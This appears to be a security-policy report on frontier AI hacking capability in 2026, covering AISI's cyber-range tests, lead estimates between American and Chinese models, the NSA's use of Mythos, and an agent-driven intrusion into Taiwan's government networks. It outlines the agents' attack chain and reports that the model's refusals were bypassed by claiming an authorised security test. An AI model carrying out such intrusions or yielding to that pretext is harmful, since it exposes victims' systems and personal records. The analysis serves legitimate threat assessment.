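Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI did not learn how well it could attack the machinery. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that AISI later tested a newer version of the model. That version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs, while every other model failed all of theirs, according to Epoch AI. The newer version also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5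 finished it in 3.

Chance can strongly affect the results of only ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent would finish three runs or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The difference between three and six is therefore weak evidence by itself that the newer version was better, though the Cooling Tower result makes this more believable.

The Last Ones was also an easy target. AISI had built a route through it, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them. Many real organisations have networks like that, but a foreign ministry or a weapons maker should be much harder to attack.

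### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many standard defensive practices. The designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two models solved the range the first time AISI used it, although the designers had expected it to stay difficult for some time. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

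| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some news coverage, by comparing the two times, compared passing a test with building one. The cost is more informative than the time, because at $168 per network, any state with access to the model could afford to attack thousands of networks.

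Both Astra models formed theories about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this in its ranges before. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

Zero Energy was still easier than a real, well-defended network. A configuration mistake gave the models access to more internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold, so the runs do not show that they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test attacks from outside and from a foothold separately. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

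AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary user would get much less help. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The unrestricted model is the right one to test when estimating what a state could do, because a government that cooperates with the developer might be able to use it.

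The most serious limit is that automated security controls were running but no human defenders investigated alarms or removed the intruder. Stealth may also be where the models have improved least. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, scored GPT-6 Astra at 52 percent on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51 percent.

Irregular's other scores help explain why GPT-6 Astra solved every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. On individual tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol already averaged 94 percent in simulated network attacks and 85 percent in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on both. Small differences like these add up over a long attack. A model that succeeds at each step 94 percent of the time has only a 14 percent chance of completing 32 steps without a failure. At 99 percent per step, the chance is 72 percent. In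 real attacks a model can often retry a failed step, which improves its odds, but a modest gain in reliability can still turn near-certain failure into regular success.

AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy by 1 December, so the result can't show whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic, or how far American models are ahead of Chinese ones.

### What "Critical" means

OpenAI rates its models' cyber skills under its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High". OpenAI defines the top level, "Critical", in two ways, and a model needs to meet only one of them:

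- It can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many well-protected, important real systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model was at this level. SecurityWeek reported that in the company's tests, Astra found two zero-days by itself, broke out of a browser's sandbox and combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and AISI said its Zero Energy results supported the rating.

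Irregular was more reserved. It found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, and thought this could endanger real systems, but the model did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The disagreement is mainly about what counts as hardened. Zero Energy had good security controls and no planted route, so it meets OpenAI's second definition on a reasonable reading, but many security professionals would not call a network hardened if nobody responds to alarms. The rating makes sense as a precaution, but it does not establish that Astra could get into a well-run defence ministry's network and stay there unnoticed.

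A Critical rating also doesn't measure the size of a lead, because it compares a model with a fixed standard, not with rival models. If a Chinese company's model met the same standard a month later, OpenAI's model would keep its rating.

### Ahead of the trend or ahead of rivals

Epoch AI has tried to measure leads in months. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test how well a model writes exploits, into a single index. Because different models have taken different tests, Epoch estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together instead of averaging the scores. A high score on a hard test therefore counts for more than the same score on an easy one.

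Epoch also corrected for flaws in the tests. ExploitGym, for example, asks models to turn 898 real vulnerabilities into exploits that run the attacker's code. Its creators estimated that only 60 to 70 percent of the vulnerabilities could be exploited this way, so Epoch treated 65 percent as a perfect score.

Epoch compared new models with the straight-line trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some people had thought the two models were equal, often because they used scores from an earlier version of Mythos Preview or from tests where both models scored near the maximum.

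How long a model's lead lasts depends on where each rival stands, not just on how far the model is ahead of the trend. Suppose the trend rises by one point a month and stands at 100 in April. A model seven months ahead scores 107. If every rival also improves by one point a month, those above the trend will reach 107 in less than seven months, and those below it will take longer.

| Rival's position | Rival's score in April | Month it reaches 107 | Length of the lead |
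|---|---|---|---|
| Three months ahead of the trend | 103 | August | 4 months |
| On the trend | 100 | November | 7 months |
| Six months behind the trend | 94 | May of the next year | 13 months |

Mythos Preview was an estimated four months ahead of GPT-5.5 and thirteen months ahead of another rival. Epoch's two intervals overlap, so the true gap with GPT-5.5 could have been very small or close to a year. The lead could end much sooner if a rival makes a sudden jump of its own, as Anthropic did in April.

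OpenAI caught up quickly on at least one test. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into exploits. Any lead Mythos Preview had over OpenAI on that test therefore lasted less than eight months.

It matters little to the United States whether Anthropic or OpenAI is ahead, because both are American companies. But the American lead in this field has come from a few laboratories, and Meta is not among them despite its money and engineers. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29 percent of runs and Mythos 5 in 37 percent, while Meta's Muse Spark scored zero.

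### How far behind China and open-weight models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, counted the months between each open-weight model's release and that of the earlier closed model it matched. Because the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, these lags show roughly how long both a Chinese spy service and everyone else have to wait for a capability.

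GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models of February. On the ranges, it matched a model from the previous November. AISI therefore estimated open-weight models' lag behind closed models at four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It considered the range results weaker evidence because they came from fewer tests. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

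Two other estimates are a little longer. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in overall ability, not just in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's index to compare GLM-5.3, a newer model, with the closed frontier.

| Who measured it | Open-weight model | What they compared | Lag |
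|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, tests from 2025 | Several | Cyber skills | 6 to 10 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

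AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because it compared open-weight models only with models that came before those two. AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July. It averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones and finished it once in ten runs. According to CAISI (2026), the best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable public ones finished six and seven runs out of ten.

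Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind on this range. It was further behind in writing exploits. On ExploitBench it scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The benchmark gives partial credit for steps such as crashing the program. Kimi K3 did not get as far as running an attacker's code in any of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20 on average.

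These results fit two of the kinds of lead that the EternalBlue case suggested. On The Last Ones, a Chinese model could do what American models did, but less reliably. In exploit writing, American models could do something that the best Chinese model tested could not do at all. The second gap looks more like what supporters of the dominance view expect, but it comes from one benchmark on one piece of software, and CAISI called its results preliminary.

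An attacker can partly make up for low reliability by trying more often. If a model has a one in ten chance of finishing an attack, ten independent attempts have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Retries can be very cheap. At list prices, AISI estimates that a full run on its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Retrying works well against many careless targets, and criminals have good reason to do it. It works badly against one alert target, because failed attempts may warn the defenders. It also doesn't help if the model lacks a necessary skill.

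Safeguards did little to restrict the Chinese models. Kimi K3 attempted everything AISI and CAISI asked it to do, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few tasks but attempted them when AISI asked again. CAISI notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards.

These estimates depend on which models companies release or let others test. American companies can have better models than the public sees, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A Chinese company or agency could also be hiding a better model.

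Booz Allen, a consulting firm that does cyber work for the US government, sees one model as clearly ahead but many others as dangerous. For *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), it tested 18 American and Chinese models on a realistic company network and used the network's logs to measure how far each one got. Only one completed the whole attack, but 17 of the 18 got into the network. Claude Mythos came first in the overall ranking, which weights finding flaws and carrying out attacks equally. Booz Allen has since tested newer models and revised the ranking.

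Booz Allen uses these results to argue that the United States must build "overmatch" in cyberspace, which would create a lot of work for firms like it. The results follow a pattern similar to AISI's and CAISI's findings, but the government tests are a better guide to the size of the gap. Booz Allen also cites the most direct evidence that these abilities extend beyond simulations. During 2026, AI models under test reached real systems, including the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

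### Whether a month is worth more than it used to be

A six-month lead means more if models improve faster. AISI measures their progress with a cyber time horizon, the longest task, measured in hours of an expert's time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

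If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a model with a lead of *L* months can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as its rival can. A six-month lead gives a ratio of about 1.7 with the older estimate of *d* and about 2.4 with the newer one. If the leader's model can do jobs that take an expert up to 24 hours, the rival's model can do jobs of up to about 14 hours on the older estimate and about 10 hours on the newer one.

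Rivals can therefore get closer in time without getting closer in ability, so a shrinking lag may not mean that the American advantage is shrinking. The midpoint of AISI's range for the open-weight lag fell from 8 months to 5.5. A lag of 8 months at the slower pace gives a ratio of 2, while 5.5 months at the faster pace gives about 2.25. The comparison is rough, because the lag and the time horizon come from different tests. AISI's two estimates of the doubling time also cover overlapping periods, so part of the change between them reflects better data rather than faster progress.

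A lead of a few months can matter a great deal for a particular target. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about four months after GPT-5.6 Sol, and it solved every run of Zero Energy, a range that the older model never solved. A state with the newer model could have taken over that network for less than $200, when the older model would have failed, at least with AISI's set-up and budget.

But states do not have to rely on a model alone. If a spy service's model can manage only ten-hour jobs, its staff can divide a longer attack into pieces, check the results and do the steps the model can't. GTG-1002's operators worked much like this in 2025. For a country with many skilled hackers, such as China, a weaker model may therefore make operations slower and more expensive, but not necessarily impossible. It would hinder a country without such people much more.

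According to The Decoder, American models have stayed ahead of Chinese ones throughout CAISI's measurements, which start in early 2025. This lead could continue for years. But on most of these tests, open-weight models have matched what the best closed models could do four to ten months later. A spy service that relies on a new AI capability must therefore expect other states, and anyone else with enough computers, to have it within a year or so, whereas the NSA had the EternalBlue exploit for more than five years.

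## Which governments get the best models

American companies make the models that score highest on the tests, but the American government does not own them. Its agencies have to get them from the companies, which also supply foreign customers. The best-documented example is the NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos, which began while the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, was trying to drop Anthropic as a supplier.

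### The NSA and Mythos

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but they disagreed about how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the designation restricts use of Claude by the military, and by contractors in their Pentagon work. Anthropic's exceptions did not cover spying on foreign governments, so it could supply the NSA without giving up its demands.

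On 19 April, twelve days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios reported that the NSA was using it. The story relied on two unnamed sources and did not establish how the agency was using the model. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

A New York Times report in May attributed the arrangement to a shortage of chips. The intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others on their classified networks, while Mythos also ran on older chips. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* adds that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved the supply. A contract then nearly complete barred the model from processing Americans' data.

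In June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to adapt Mythos for offensive operations. Its unnamed sources expected the model to help the agency get into networks in countries such as China or Iran. The sources did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*.

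The NSA seems to have first tried Mythos on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and only then explored offensive uses (Curry, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*). Microsoft had the same model through Project Glasswing, so any flaw the NSA found this way might not stay secret for long.

Later in June, the government's own export controls interrupted the NSA's access to Mythos 5. The controls covered Anthropic's newest models and cut off foreign citizens, including some of the engineers who built them. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and on 19 June some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5, according to two unnamed people cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One of the two thought the agency might keep earlier versions. The government lifted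 the ban on foreigners after two weeks without a public explanation.

By August, the NSA was using versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test the American military's defences and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. This comes from unnamed officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. One official who had recently left the government said giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

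| Claim | Who supports it publicly |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk | The Pentagon itself, in open court |
| The NSA tested Mythos on American classified networks | Senator Mark Warner by name, citing the NSA's director |
| Anthropic engineers worked inside the NSA | Only unnamed sources |
| The NSA used Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks | Only unnamed sources, in two newspapers |
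| The NSA broke into a foreign network with Mythos | Nobody |

Senator Warner said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. An American official then told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised exercise to test internal networks. These accounts are good evidence that such an exercise took place, but not of how well Mythos did.

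The reports of offensive work are believable because two newspapers heard similar accounts two months apart, and finding ways into foreign networks is the NSA's job. But the newspapers may have shared sources, and some sources probably wanted to keep the model, which gave them a reason to call it indispensable. The NSA has been more open about what it wants. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

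The legal dispute was still open in late November. The Pentagon had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic petitioned that court on 13 October, and Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

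The outcome may matter less to the NSA than to the rest of the military. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says that the ban exempted supplies to the agency. The wider Pentagon has replaced Claude with other companies' models almost everywhere, and officials say they installed a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Because several American companies are near the frontier, Washington can lose one supplier and keep its lead. But the NSA is short of chips, which can limit its use of even the models it is allowed to have.

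### Civilian defenders and allies

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that CISA, the agency that protects American civilian networks, did not have Mythos. CISA received full access around 10 June, at least seven weeks after the NSA, and still lacked clear guidance from the White House, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

American agencies may also get future models early, because an executive order asks companies to give the government their most advanced models 30 days before other outsiders get them. Companies can refuse, but if they agree, the extra month would be a useful addition to a lead of roughly four to ten months over open-weight models, particularly for an agency that already has a list of targets.

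Among the allies, Britain has the clearest access. The NSA's British counterparts have said publicly that they can get Mythos through the AI Security Institute. The institute also tested OpenAI's Astra models without their cyber safeguards, so British officials know what the unrestricted versions can do. But permission to test a model may not cover using it for espionage, and neither government has said whether Britain's spies may do so.

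Other European governments had less access. Curry reports that by June the organisations with access included governments, large banks and service providers in Europe. Many others were still asking for it, and those that had it could lose it. The June controls treated citizens of allied countries like any other foreigners, although the American government quickly reversed them. An ally that builds its defences around an American model therefore has to consider what it would do if Washington withdrew the model. Repeated threats to withdraw access could push Europeans towards Chinese models. American companies would then lose customers, and the threats would do little to stop Europeans from getting the capability.

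### What China can draw on

John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, has compared AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons". The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, until the first Soviet test in August 1949, while American experts put China's AI models about six months behind, or less, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Nuclear weapons also belonged to governments from the start, whereas private companies build and sell AI models.

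China is probably years behind in making advanced chips. Even if Chinese companies can train good models, the supply of chips limits how many copies a spy service can run at once. But American policy on chips has been inconsistent. In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling one of its AI chips in China, then allowed sales that July in return for a share of the revenue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, complained that the government's first use of export controls on AI models was against an American company.

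Some Chinese officials have privately raised arms control for AI. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official now at Georgetown University, thinks they recognise a gap that may favour the United States, and finds them more willing to discuss AI than nuclear weapons or missile defence. If he is right, people in Beijing take the American lead seriously. But a state that only wanted to slow down a competitor would also propose limits, so the officials' interest in arms control doesn't show how large Beijing thinks the gap is.

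China has substantial resources of its own, including its companies' open-weight models. Its hackers also don't need a model to get into any network where they already have access. Before models like Mythos existed, they had broken into American communications networks, water systems and power grids in the campaigns that American officials call Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon.

Chinese law gives the state another source of vulnerabilities. Since September 2021, companies that make network products in China have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. The American government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers flaws that agencies already hold and does not require companies to report what they find. If China's security services can see the ministry's reports, they learn of some flaws before most users have a fix. AI should make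 this access more valuable, because Chinese companies that search their products with better tools will find more flaws to report. Most of these flaws would be useful only briefly, though, since the maker also knows about them and can fix them.

### The Five Eyes warning and forecasts for 2028

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about frontier AI, writing that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) links the warning to concern that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could quickly catch up with American models.

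The agencies' own claim that assumptions now expire within months is more accurate than the headline. Anyone who planned in March around what Claude Opus 4.6 could do had to reconsider in April. The headline said AI-powered attacks were months away, but attackers had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign nine months earlier.

In June 2026, Britain's NCSC judged that by 2028 attackers would probably be using AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. In its annual review in November, the NCSC said it expected Russia and China to use AI routinely to pursue their geopolitical goals. It also thought AI was more likely to improve and scale up existing techniques than to find entirely new vulnerabilities (AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026)).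 The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) adds that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

The forecast of routine use looks safe, and perhaps too cautious, since Russian hackers were already using Claude throughout their intrusions in 2026. The judgement about new vulnerabilities is more debatable. In the week before the review came out, governments and companies were rushing to fix two critical flaws in a programming language behind 70 percent of the world's websites, which researchers had found with AI's help. But the NCSC was forecasting what attackers will mostly do, and they have little reason to use a new flaw on a target that still has an old one.

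If the NCSC is right, having the best model matters less than the tests suggest. Many weaker models can find an unpatched server and exploit a published flaw in it, so a state with the second-best or fifth-best model could take part in most of the activity the NCSC expects.

### Levelling or amplifying

People disagree about whether AI will narrow or widen the gap between strong and weak states. One argument that it will narrow the gap is that AI can supply much of the labour of skilled hackers to anyone who pays for it. These hackers are scarce, take years to train and often prefer private-sector salaries, so a small country may never have more than a few dozen. At the list prices AISI used, a thousand attempts on its simulated networks with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, would cost about $46,000, less than a tenth of what Google's researchers estimated one expert earns in a year.

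The other argument is that AI will amplify the advantages of states that are already strong. These states have better models and more computers to run them on. They already have access to many targets, sometimes through intrusions made years earlier. They also have analysts who can read what their hackers steal and officials who know what to do with it.

A toy example helps to show where the two arguments disagree. Suppose a large state has 1,000 operators, a small one has 50, and AI labour does the same work as human labour. The ratio between them is then:

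(large state's operators + its AI labour) ÷ (small state's operators + its AI labour)

The table counts AI labour in operators, so 500 means as much work as 500 people would do.

| AI labour added | Large state's total | Small state's total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 20 to 1 |
| 500 for each state | 1,500 | 550 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 10,000 for each state | 11,000 | 10,050 | 1.1 to 1 |
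| 10 for every human operator | 11,000 | 550 | 20 to 1 |
| 20 per operator for the large state, 5 for the small one | 21,000 | 300 | 70 to 1 |

If both states get the same amount of AI labour, the ratio falls towards one, because human operators become a small part of each total. If each gets AI labour in proportion to its resources, the ratio stays at 20 however cheap AI becomes. The ratio rises above 20 only if the large state gets more AI labour per operator than the small one, through better models or more computers.

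AI can greatly increase what the small state can do even if the ratio between the two states' labour stays the same, because the number of worthwhile targets is limited. Suppose each state wants to get into 500 networks, and each network takes one operator's labour. Without AI, the large state, with 1,000 operators, can cover all 500, while the small state, with 50 operators, can cover only 50. If AI adds ten units of labour per operator, the small state has 550 units and can also cover all 500. The large state has 10,500 units left over, which it can use on harder targets or to regain access faster after defenders remove it.

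Now suppose the small state has only enough analysts to use material from 100 networks, while the large state can use everything it takes. Both have broken into the same number of networks, but the small state gets a fifth as much useful intelligence. Whether this bottleneck lasts depends on whether AI can do the analysts' work too. The NSA's cybersecurity chief said that with AI, tasks that take days or weeks will be done "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). A small intelligence service could buy similar tools, but an agency with vast stores of old data has more for them to search.

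In the example, a unit of AI labour is equally good whichever state uses it. This is roughly true against easy targets but false against hard ones. Repeated attempts with a cheap model can work against a careless target, but they can't supply a skill the model lacks, such as advanced exploit writing. AI should therefore make states more equal in ordinary espionage and increase the leaders' advantage against well-defended targets for as long as the gap between models lasts.

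### What states have done so far

Russia's use of AI fits the amplifying argument best. Midnight Blizzard already knew whom it wanted to spy on and how to reach them, and Claude helped it do more of this spying. But weaker intelligence services could also get Claude through false accounts. Russia's power to threaten its neighbours does not depend on AI. Britain and EU states blame Russia's FSB security service for a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid that could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people. AsiaOne's account of the attack mentions no role for AI.

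On balance, the evidence from North Korea suggests that AI narrows the gap in cyber capability between states. AI gave the country's undercover remote workers fluent English and routine programming skills, which an isolated country would otherwise struggle to supply in quantity. North Korea had already been a serious cyber power for years before it had this help.

Iran's security forces used Claude mainly for surveillance. One unit claimed to have profiled thousands of Iranians, which is evidence that weaker states won't always lack analysts. But the unit was studying its own citizens in its own language. Documents from a foreign weapons programme are harder to understand, and an analyst who doesn't know the subject may not notice fabricated details in the model's output.

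There is much less evidence about smaller powers. The consultant who used Claude to design a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service showed that a poor state can now obtain a tool that once required a large technical staff, but the system was not designed to break into foreign networks. The strongest evidence that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger powers comes from a small team in Changsha that included undergraduates. The team was not a state, but many governments could hire one like it.

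So far, the states that worry Western agencies most are the same as before. In November, the head of the NCSC singled out China, Russia and Iran, and the agency called China's activity the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge facing Britain. This is some evidence against the view that AI is quickly narrowing the gap between weaker and stronger states. But Western agencies and American AI companies look hardest for Western governments' adversaries, so a small state that used AI to spy on its neighbour might not appear in their reports.

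## The 2026 intrusion into Taiwan's government networks

The evidence on the July 2026 intrusion into Taiwan's government networks comes mainly from the attackers' own files. Dream, an Israeli security company, found 1,395 of them in an online archive and published its analysis on 12 August. Dream did not name the country, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan. By contrast, most of what is known about GTG-1002, the group that used Claude for espionage in 2025, comes from the company that ran the model.

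### What the agents did

The operation ran from 1 to 4 July, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. The attackers built their system on Hermes and OpenClaw, two free, open-source agentic frameworks. It worked in 12 waves and ran up to eight agents at once, each with its own target or technique. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes roughly this sequence:

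1. Starting from one government web portal, the agents mapped 21 systems connected by a single sign-on service, which lets staff use one login for many systems.
2. They read the service's public documentation and searched its sample code for mistakes.
3. They got in through test features that developers had left switched on, and by guessing passwords based on employee numbers. The guessing gave them 85 accounts.
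4. They tried the accounts on other internal systems, which asked for no further proof of identity. It worked for 84 of the 85.
5. They copied more than 2,500 personnel records, along with internal passwords and network details.
6. They looked for similar weaknesses at government suppliers, the nuclear safety agency, a government email system and at least seven energy companies.

CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes Dream as saying only that the agents scanned the nuclear agency and the energy companies. Some accounts go further and say the agents moved into them.

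None of these steps required a zero-day, but the system had an unusual way of deciding what to do next. It rated each finding by the evidence for it, then rated chains of steps by how many it had already confirmed and how likely it was to get stuck. When an approach failed, it searched vulnerability databases and published research for techniques that suited the target's software, and used them in the next wave.

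Before trying the 85 accounts on other systems, it estimated a 99 percent chance of success. This was a fairly easy prediction, because all the accounts went through the same sign-on service, so once one had worked, the others probably would too.

The system also discarded seven false findings, including a supposed database flaw that was really a timeout on an email server. GTG-1002's operators had to catch such errors themselves. If agents can now check each other's work well enough, attackers need fewer people. But the description of these checks comes from the system's own logs, so the checks may have worked less well than described.

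### What Taiwan confirmed

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed on 13 August that AI agents were used in an attack on government agencies. It had noticed unusual activity in July and began issuing warnings on 20 July, 16 days after the last wave. The ministry said the affected agencies had "handled" the incident, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). The agencies may well have fixed the vulnerabilities, but that would not recover the stolen personnel records.

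This makes the intrusion better established than GTG-1002's break-ins, whose victims Anthropic did not name. But the counts of systems, accounts and records come from Dream, which sells security to governments and says they "simply aren't ready" for autonomous AI.

The ministry found a "hybrid approach" that combined conventional hacking with AI agents (Liu, *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*), whereas headlines described a fully autonomous operation. Dream calls the attack "near-autonomous". Kevin Surace of the security firm TokenCore also prefers that term, because people chose the targets, set the goals and assembled the framework (SC Media, *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*). The two descriptions are compatible if people did a lot of preparation and the agents then ran most of the four days by themselves.

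Neither Dream nor the ministry has said who was responsible. The system's internal status reports were in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and its analysis of the targets was in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. This suggests that the operator spoke Chinese, but a Chinese speaker could work for a state, for a contractor or alone. An attacker could also have used Simplified Chinese to put the blame on China.

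Dream could not determine which AI model the attackers used (Lee, 2026, *Dark models*). Several news stories describe the model as open-source, but only the two frameworks are known to be, and they can also run a closed model over the internet. The model refused some steps until the operators told it that the work was an authorised security test. These refusals don't show that it was closed, since some open-weight models also refuse requests.

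The American lead in AI did not protect Taiwan, whether the attackers used a Chinese model or an American one. If the model was Chinese, they did not need an American one to get into a government's systems. If it was American, the provider's monitoring failed to stop them in time, perhaps because four days was too short.

### What "more than doubled" means

On 24 August, Bloomberg reported a broader claim from TeamT5, a Taiwanese company that tracks hacking groups. TeamT5 said Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI and using it to write malicious software. TeamT5 could not always identify which model the groups used, but it found that DeepSeek's models were especially popular.

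NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a reprint of the Bloomberg story, gives some detail on how the groups used AI. One, which TeamT5 calls Grimfengxi, had DeepSeek write exploits. Teleboyi used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's web domains. Huapi used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system. TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs from such operations, so the evidence that the groups used these models is fairly direct.

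The evidence for the doubling is much weaker. The story gives no starting figure, period, success rate or definition of an attack, which could be anything from one scan of a server to a campaign lasting months. TeamT5's count may also have risen because the groups hired more people or received more orders, or because TeamT5 became better at spotting them.

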